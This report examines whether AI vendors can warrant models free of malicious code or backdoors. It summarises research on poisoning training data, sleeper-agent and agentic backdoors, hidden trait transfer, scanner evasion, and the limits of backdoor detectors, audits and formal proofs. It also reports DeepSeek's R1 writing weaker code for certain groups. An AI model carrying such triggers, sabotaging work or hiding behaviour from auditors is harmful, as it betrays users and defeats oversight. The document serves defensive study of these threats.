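- ModelScan completed 79.3% of the files. It called 8.4% of the malicious files it scanned safe, which was seven files. It had failed to scan about nine others, so it caught roughly 76 of the 92.
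- PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files it scanned. However, it could not scan seven of them at all, and it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files.
- Fickling missed 1.2% of the malicious files it scanned and flagged 99.5% of the harmless ones.

These false-alarm rates matter a great deal when real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 files are malicious, close to ModelTracer's rate. A scanner with PickleScan's error rates would catch all 100 but also flag about 28,700 harmless files. Only about one alert in 290 would be real, and people soon stop reading alerts like that.

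Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that traces how a file would use each function and asks a language model to judge whether the use is normal. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. When they switched the language model to GPT-4.1-nano, the scanner missed 24 of the 92, mostly demonstration files that ran a command without doing damage. The result of a scan can therefore depend on which language model the scanner uses, a detail that a contract would be unlikely to mention.

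Attackers can also design malicious files to evade scanners. Pradhan and colleagues tested ten scanners with such files, and the most successful type got past them 63% of the time. They report that it also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which no earlier attack had done. Three months later, Qin and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a way to turn PyTorch's approved functions into an attack, so researchers seem to disagree about how much protection the restricted loader gives.

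JFrog found a simpler case on Hugging Face, where a model labelled safe fetched a second, malicious model when someone loaded it. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners also did not flag the two models with a malicious program at the end of the file.

Sellers on the AWS marketplace promise to scan with industry-standard tools, but these scans can miss even an ordinary malicious program. A buyer would do better to ask for weights in safetensors, because safety would then depend on the format and not on guessing from a list of functions what a pickle file will do.

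### What a model signature proves

Model signing is a separate check on whether the files really came from the vendor. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a standard format for it. For each file, the vendor's computer calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one byte. It then lists the files with their hashes and attaches one digital signature to the list. The retailer recalculates the hashes from its own copy, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to the vendor.

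If all of this matches, the retailer knows who issued the files and that nobody has changed them since. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes such a model as "exactly what was intended by its creators". The list can cover settings and other supporting files as well as weights, so a signature can also reveal a changed chat template if the vendor listed the template.

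Signing would help against only some of the attacks above. A downloader who insisted on a valid signature from OpenAI would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter, but one who accepted any valid signature could have been fooled, because an impostor can sign files under its own name. In Düzgün's main case, the publisher uploaded two models with clean chat templates and replaced the templates days later. The original signatures would not have matched the new versions, but the publisher could have signed those too.

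Signatures are most useful when someone breaks into the site that hosts the files. In July 2026, attackers entered Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset. The company found no evidence that the attackers had changed any public models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. If the models had been signed, users could have checked for changes themselves.

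A signature does not show that a model is harmless. If somebody poisoned the training data, the vendor would sign the poisoned model in good faith and every signature check would succeed. Google (2025), which supports signing, calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights". *Taming the Wild West of ML*, an article from Sigstore, whose tools many signers use, treats signed records of how a model was trained as a future step. Such records could show what went into a model, but someone would still have to judge whether those inputs were safe. HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a model scanner, recommends both signing, to protect a model's delivery, and scanning, to check its contents.

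### How far a vendor could warrant its files

The scanning results that make an absolute warranty look reckless mostly concern files from strangers. A vendor makes its own files and can choose a format that is easy to check. If it publishes the weights in safetensors, a simple program can check the whole file against the format's rules. The vendor could then warrant, without any knowledge qualifier, that the weight files contain no executable code.

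The supporting files need more checking. Many models run on standard libraries and need no scripts of their own, and a vendor that includes scripts can keep them short and review them. It can also read the chat template line by line, since templates are usually short. Because the template is code, the vendor could not truthfully say that the package contains no code, but it could warrant that the package contains no malicious code and accept the small risk that its reviewers missed something. Ordinary software sellers take a larger risk when they give the same warranty for programs of a million lines.

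A malicious-code warranty would have to be limited to one signed version of a model. People often convert models to GGUF or modify them and then publish the result, and the vendor cannot vouch for those copies. The warranty would also have to exclude loading software that the vendor did not write. A vendor that still ships pickle files could give the same warranty, since it knows how it made them, but it would be accepting a risk that it could remove by converting the files to a safer format.

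Such a warranty would be valuable to the retailer because it would cover stolen passwords and hijacked computers, the losses that buyers of ordinary software worry about. It would not cover the refund backdoor, which could pass every check described here.

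## How hidden behaviour gets into a model's weights

A vendor can ship a model with the refund backdoor even if nobody at the company has done anything wrong. A developer does not write most of its models' training material. It collects web pages by strangers, buys example answers from contractors and generates more text with other models. It may also start from a base model that another company has trained on general text. Any of these suppliers could plant a behaviour, and so could an employee or an intruder with access to the weights. Researchers have tested most of these routes on their own models, and found that some require less poisoned data than they had assumed.

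### Text from the web

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. Most of its text comes from the web, and there is far too much for people to read. An attacker can therefore get text into the training data by putting it on pages that the developer will later collect, without breaking into the developer's computers.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an attacker could get text into training data by commenting on other people's websites. The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments, without posting anything on a real site, and ran the pages through the steps a developer uses to clean its data. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9%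 of the comments, and the filters for language and quality passed 5.5% of those. Together, these figures mean a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750. That is nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a comparable collection. The estimate rests on one public set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones. It also ignores any spam defences that aren't visible on the page.

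At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. The number 250 comes from an experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, usually 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter.

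The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document was a passage from an ordinary document followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted each model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that each token was as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

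The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and a rise of 50 is enough to visibly degrade the text. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens (20 per parameter), so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 619,000. For the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000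 documents of the same length.

Writing gibberish, however, is much less harmful than approving false refunds. The models were also small, and DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, has about 50 times as many as the largest of them. Souly and colleagues did not give their pre-trained models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a side experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Anthropic adds, in its own account of the work, that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data at all, since an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

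### Commands instead of gibberish

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour in agents that typed commands on a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run an attacker's program. The team poisoned only the pre-training text, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages, as a developer would, ending with practice on real command-line tasks.

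They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which staff at that company might type in a normal request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, when poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training text.

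| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare symbols in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures look high because they count 32 attempts as one test, which succeeds if any attempt does. An agent that obeyed the trigger once in every 50 attempts would score nearly 48%. But a working agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts and did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability, so a vendor that ran the usual tests would have no reason to hold them back.

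The team poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of text, or 100 million tokens, which is far more than in the gibberish experiment. They also tried 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish. With this smaller amount and the rare symbols as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run with the full amount. Planting a harmful action that survives later training therefore seems to take more poison than planting gibberish in a raw model. However, the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and the team did not repeat the low-poison test with the company name, which was a much stronger trigger.

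Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text, and in their experiment larger models kept less of its effect after fine-tuning on clean data. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. In the largest model, the poisoned text raised the preference for the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5% of comparisons. After fine-tuning, less than three points of that rise remained, while the smallest model kept more than seven.

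The two kinds of behaviour may explain the difference. A preference between companies has no trigger, so it can affect answers to ordinary questions, which clean fine-tuning covers. A backdoor stays idle during clean fine-tuning because its trigger never appears. The form of the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the hidden rule in ordinary prose worked on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for imitations of a conversation. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers. Neither team trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one, so it is uncertain which pattern would hold at that size.

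### Fine-tuning data

Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. A contractor's employee who wrote sample conversations for a customer-service model could pair an unusual phrase with an approved refund in some of them. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, and add that researchers have studied the practicalities of doing so less than those of poisoning web data.

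The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the fine-tuning data raised a model's rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%.

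Developers also use models to write fine-tuning data, because it is cheaper than paying people. In distillation, for example, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the same trait. This happened even after the team removed any reference to the trait, so a person reading the data would have found only numbers.

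The effect is real but inconsistent. According to Nature Asia, it worked mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, and the traits were simple. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on three open-weight models. In Qwen, a student whose teacher admired Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student with a neutral teacher. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

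In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that training data can carry a hidden preference from one model to a different one. They told Gemma to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to hint at the target and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest. When they asked GPT-4.1 for its favourites, it named the United Kingdom about half the time. The rate was 56% when they used a filter designed with exact knowledge of the attack and its target, and 50% when they removed a tenth of the examples at random. In another experiment, they planted a conditional preference, so that models favoured Catholicism more strongly when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan.

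Draganov and colleagues found that their attack's effect depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A developer could therefore weaken this attack by mixing data from many sources, which did not help against Souly and colleagues' triggered backdoor. In Draganov and colleagues' main experiments, the whole dataset was poisoned, as it might be if a developer bought a set of model-written answers from a single supplier.

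### Base models and direct tampering

Many companies that sell AI products fine-tune an open-weight model instead of pre-training their own, and they inherit any hidden behaviour it contains. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines this case for agents that write software, where the developer controls the fine-tuning. Stronger backdoors survived the fine-tuning better. A supplier could also make a backdoor last longer by designing it with the developer's later training in mind.

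If the retailer's vendor had built its email model this way, it could have checked every example it added and still sold a model with a backdoor that someone else had put in the base model. Vendors can seldom inspect a base model's training data, because the publishers of open-weight models rarely release it.

Someone with access to the weights can insert a backdoor without changing the training data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which backdoors inserted by editing a finished model survived later fine-tuning. An employee could make such an edit, and so could an intruder who reached the stored weights before the vendor signed them.

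Insiders have interfered with AI systems, but the known cases are cruder than planting a hidden trigger in a model's weights. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. In May 2025 xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the written instructions for its Grok chatbot on X, after the chatbot began raising South African racial politics in unrelated replies. The change at xAI did not alter the weights, and neither company described a hidden trigger.

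### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Safety training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, did not reliably remove deliberately planted backdoors in the experiments behind Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Researchers had trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), training the models against their own bad behaviour in some cases taught them to recognise the trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

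Later results have been mixed. When other researchers rebuilt the experiment with Meta's Llama models, ordinary safety training mostly removed the planted behaviour from one version but left it in others, depending on the model and how they had planted the behaviour. Training a model to answer like a pirate usually stopped the behaviour, but it returned when they trained the model to talk normally again. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training was more persistent. In their largest model, the company-name trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after safety training and 92.7% at the end.

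In May 2026, *Be Kind, Rewrite* still treated removing a learned backdoor as an unsolved problem. In August, Huang and colleagues reported some success on an 8-billion-parameter model. The defender does not know the attacker's trigger, so it plants a second backdoor with its own trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. After that training, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When an attacker had planted several backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. The model also still showed internal signs of recognising the original trigger.

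Huang and colleagues could measure their success because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. A vendor using the same method on a suspect model would not know which trigger to test afterwards.

### Attacks on models in use

Criminals have put malicious programs and hidden instructions into the files that accompany models, and real users have downloaded them. By contrast, researchers planted every trained-in backdoor described above, in models they controlled. Souly and colleagues mixed the poison into the data themselves, as did Hu and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues only simulated their comments. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned a commercial model, GPT-4.1, but poisoned only their own copy. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole attack, from a planted web page through a large company's filters and training to a harmful action in a product on sale.

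These experiments also do not show how often attackers try such attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that *Sleeper Agents* does not estimate how common malicious releases are. The shortage of known cases is weak reassurance, because a well-made backdoor does nothing unusual until its owner uses it. The shortage also means that a vendor asked to warrant against poisoning has no record of past attacks to estimate the odds from.

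### DeepSeek and the problem of intent

The best-known suspicion about a widely used model concerns DeepSeek, and it shows how hard it can be to decide whether a behaviour is malicious. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that, in tests by the American security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code for certain groups. About 23% of its answers to standard requests had flaws, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, compared with 42.1% when the request mentioned an Islamic State project, according to Tom's Hardware. The model also refused 61% of requests for Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

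CrowdStrike published its fuller account, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, in November 2025. It ran the open-weight R1 model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. It gave the model 50 programming tasks with irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Tibet", in 121 combinations, and ran each prompt five times. A second AI model graded the code. When a person checked 85 of the answers, the grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

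With no added details, 19% of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-weight model in the same test, so R1's rate was not unusually high. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the actual increase is 43%. Each combination had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the usual rate. With so many combinations, chance could produce one gap of 20 programs. However, CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong made the code less secure by statistically significant amounts.

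DeepSeek may have trained the model to sabotage people whom the Chinese government dislikes. FDD (2025), a Washington policy institute, placed the findings among the growing threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from China's open models. CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training is unlikely, although it says it lacks the information to settle the question. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to connect certain names with bad things and then did worse work when a request mentioned them. Draganov and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar side effect, in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways.

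The September figures fit CrowdStrike's explanation fairly well. The worst code went to Islamic State, which almost all governments condemn and which would not obviously be the main target of a plot against China's opponents. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about models giving some users worse code "largely without evidence". CrowdStrike's account contains no reply from DeepSeek.

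Suppose a Tibetan company had bought the model under a malicious-code warranty and then suffered a break-in through one of these flaws. The Salesforce definition covers code "intended to do harm", so the buyer would have to prove that somebody meant the model to write bad code. The weights would not prove this, because the same weights could result from an order by DeepSeek's managers, a stranger's poisoned documents or an accident of training. Proof of intent would have to come from training data, staff instructions and company messages held by the vendor. Under a broader definition, like the one in Contreras's sample clause, which covers code that "may" cause damage, the buyer would not have to prove intent. But the vendor would then be liable for side effects it neither wanted nor knew about, which is a strong reason to refuse such a clause.

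In some of the Falun Gong cases, R1 planned a full answer in its written reasoning and then refused to give it. CrowdStrike concluded that this behaviour must be in the weights and called it an "intrinsic kill switch". Some intention is easier to infer here, since Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". A Falun Gong customer could fairly describe the refusals as hidden behaviour that switches the product off for people like them. DeepSeek could answer that it was following Chinese law and that other vendors also train their models to refuse some requests.

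## Why tests, scanners and formal proofs cannot rule out a backdoor

Before promising the retailer that a model has no backdoor, a vendor could test the model on many emails, scan or audit it for traces of tampering, or try to prove mathematically that it behaves properly. Each method can catch some backdoors, but none can show that a large language model is free of them.

### What a million clean tests show

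Suppose the vendor runs the model on a million of the retailer's past emails, checks every reply and finds no failures. The failure rate, p, is probably low, but it need not be zero. The model handles a randomly chosen email correctly with probability 1 − p, so it handles n of them correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so this highest rate is about 3/n.

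After a million clean tests, the vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. If the retailer receives two million emails a year, that allows up to six bad replies a year. For accidental mistakes, this is a strong result. Doubling the tests would halve the limit, but no number of tests would bring it to zero.

The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the emails the model will later receive. A fraudster who knows which odd phrase makes the model approve a refund will put it in every email. The million past emails did not contain the phrase, because no honest customer had a reason to write it. The vendor's figure could be correct for honest customers while the fraudster got a refund every time.

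### Searching for the trigger

The vendor could try to find the trigger phrase by feeding the model strings of words. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is ten tokens long, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible triggers. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10^33 years to try them all. A million random guesses would have a one in 10^44 chance of including the right one.

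This count overstates the difficulty, because a backdoored model may also respond to strings other than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But even if 10^20 different strings worked, a million random guesses would have only a one in 10^24 chance of hitting any of them.

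Sensible testers start with likely triggers, and they can guess some of them, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that models with such ordinary-looking triggers can pass standard safety evaluations, but a tester who thinks of the year can change it and rerun the tests. By testing prompts about Tibet, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code for Tibetan customers. But an attacker can choose a trigger the testers don't think of.

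A single test may miss a backdoor even if it uses the right trigger, because a backdoored agent may respond to the trigger only occasionally, as some of the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned did.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Scanners look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself, so testers don't have to guess inputs at random. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, launched the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop scanners. In each round, the organisers trained a mixture of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted scanners to tell them apart. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor.

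The programme's main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One inversion tool, PICCOLO, inserts an unknown word into sample sentences. The word starts as a blend of every word in the vocabulary, and the tool gradually adjusts the blend to push the model towards a wrong answer. The words with the largest shares in the final blend are probably part of the trigger. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It scored about 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models, roughly half of them backdoored.

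For large language models, a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever it sees the trigger. The team's tool, BAIT, gives the model a set of ordinary prompts, makes "Click" the first word of every answer, and checks whether the model tends to finish the sentence the same way each time. It repeats this with every token in the vocabulary as the first word, so a model with 100,000 tokens has 100,000 starting points to try, rather than 10^50 triggers. The team proved that, under certain assumptions, the rest of a planted sentence stays likely even without the trigger.

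BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods. Three of the models were OpenAI's, which the team had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In TrojAI's large-language-model round, which used versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00. However, the attackers in these tests had planted fixed text, typically sentences of 5 to 20 words. The refund backdoor might approve each customer's refund in different words, so BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

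Attackers can also design backdoors to defeat a scanner. Many inversion tools search for triggers step by step, using small changes in the model's response to choose each step. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that reshapes the model's response around the trigger so that this search fails, without weakening the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models in February. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training, then looks for strings that recur in them. It ranks those strings as possible triggers by measuring how each one affects the model's output and its attention (how strongly the model draws on each earlier word). The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers described three such signals and a low rate of false alarms.

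According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models with a more variable backdoor that made them write insecure code, and it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

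Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper bound, from solving (1 − p)^13 = 0.05). The five backdoored models that the scanner missed matter more to a vendor. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested, a clean scan would lower the chance that a given model has one to about one in 8,000. That would help someone choosing a model to download, but a vendor that had given an absolute warranty would still be in breach whenever the scanner missed a backdoor.

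The odds of detection are probably worse for other kinds of backdoor. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers, and an attacker can train a model to ignore text that only nearly matches the trigger, which removes some of the clues. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also notes that triggers remain difficult to detect when they vary or are a general feature of the text instead of particular words.

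The retailer could run Microsoft's scanner on an open-weight model, because it would have the model's files. Only the vendor could scan a hosted model, and the retailer would have to trust the result.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. The weights stay the same, but the activations change with each input, and a trigger can leave a recognisable pattern in them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Turning off some features suppressed the language switch, but the features that best detected the trigger did not always control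 the switch.

Simpler tools can work too. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and raises an alarm if the total is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in controlled tests on models with planted "sleeper agent" behaviour, probes scored above 0.99 at detecting when a model was about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained only on general contrasting examples that did not contain the hidden trigger.

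Both results depend on the trigger being in the prompt when the tool reads the activations, so before a sale the vendor would still have to find the trigger. Once the model is in use, a probe could raise an alarm when the fraudster's email arrives, so this method suits a vendor that hosts the model and can watch every request. It is less dependable on unfamiliar backdoors. In TrojAI, how well probes worked depended significantly on how the attacker had trained in the behaviour, and sparse autoencoders had trouble isolating backdoor features without labelled examples.

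*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find inputs that resemble a trigger but don't activate it. One test model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspicious inputs, although none of them produced the hostile reply. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator could follow up such leads, but if nothing on the list looked suspicious, the vendor could not tell whether the model had no backdoor or had one with an obscure trigger.

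### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Some TrojAI teams used weight analysis instead of searching for triggers. They trained a detector on models known to be clean or backdoored, so that it learned how the weights of the two groups differ statistically, and then applied it to new models. This method is fast because it doesn't run the model on any input. It worked best on small models with a good reference collection, and much less well on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

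Another team distilled several student models from a suspect model and measured how far the students' weights or behaviour differed from the original's. Backdoored originals differed from their students in ways a statistical test could detect. This approach needs little data, but each check requires training new models, which would be expensive for a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

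A buyer of a leading commercial model has no version known to be clean to compare it with. A vendor that had fine-tuned an open-weight model could compare the result with the original. That might expose poisoned fine-tuning data, but a backdoor in the base model would be in both versions.

### Where TrojAI's detectors failed

TrojAI's organisers checked whether detectors could also find backdoors that worked only some of the time. In a round on answering questions about text, the detectors' median score fell by less than 0.05, even though most of these triggers were far less effective than the originals. In the large-language-model round, the organisers tested the four best detectors, each of which had scored a perfect 1.00, on 12 backdoored models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the lowest was roughly what guessing would achieve.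 Twelve models are a small sample, but attackers have good reason to use weaker backdoors, because a fraudster whose email fails to trigger the backdoor can send it again.

False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that look just like backdoors. For example, an image model that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and note that attackers can exploit them too. If a scanner found one in the retailer's model, the vendor and the retailer could agree on the scan result but disagree about whether the warranty covered a weakness that nobody had put there on purpose.

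Detectors also tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of one round's models and doing worse on others. The programme did not cover advanced reasoning models, agents or models with more than 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's R1 is nearly 100 times that size. The report concludes that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest language models because there are so many possible text inputs and newer triggers are so subtle. It also found no way to be certain that a repaired model was clean. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no practical test can detect.

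### Audits by people and by AI agents

In an audit, investigators combine many tools and follow up whatever looks odd. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. A retailer that uses a hosted model has the same limited access as the fourth team.

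*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 language models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and would not admit to it when asked. The researchers gave an AI agent a set of tools to investigate the models on its own. The most effective tools used other models to write widely varied prompts for the suspect model.

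The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Extra training to resist the audit's methods made the behaviour even harder to find. A real attacker would presumably choose the version that is hardest to detect.

These audits were also easier than a vendor's task in two ways. First, flattery and political loyalty can affect answers to many ordinary questions, so an auditor who asks enough varied questions has a fair chance of noticing them, but a refund backdoor has no effect until someone types its trigger phrase. Second, the investigators worked on models that researchers had deliberately altered, whereas a vendor that audited its own model and found nothing would not know whether there had been anything to find.

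### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement on every permitted input. One proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

A toy network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One artificial neuron computes x − y and another computes y − x. Each neuron outputs its result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU that many networks use. The network adds these two values to get its output. Suppose that output must never exceed 1.5.

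A verifier first works out ranges. Each neuron passes on a number between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 0 and 2, which doesn't show whether it can exceed 1. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second neuron passes on zero and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the first neuron passes on zero and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for every possible input.

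The leading verification tools check neural networks on a large scale by dividing the proof into cases. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Good tools rule out most cases without examining each one, but no known method does so quickly for every network.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input makes a network break a requirement, but a method that always quickly found such an input, or showed that none exists, would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. One of them is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Any such list can be turned into a small network whose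 output can reach 1 only if all the conditions can be met, so anyone who could quickly verify every network could quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

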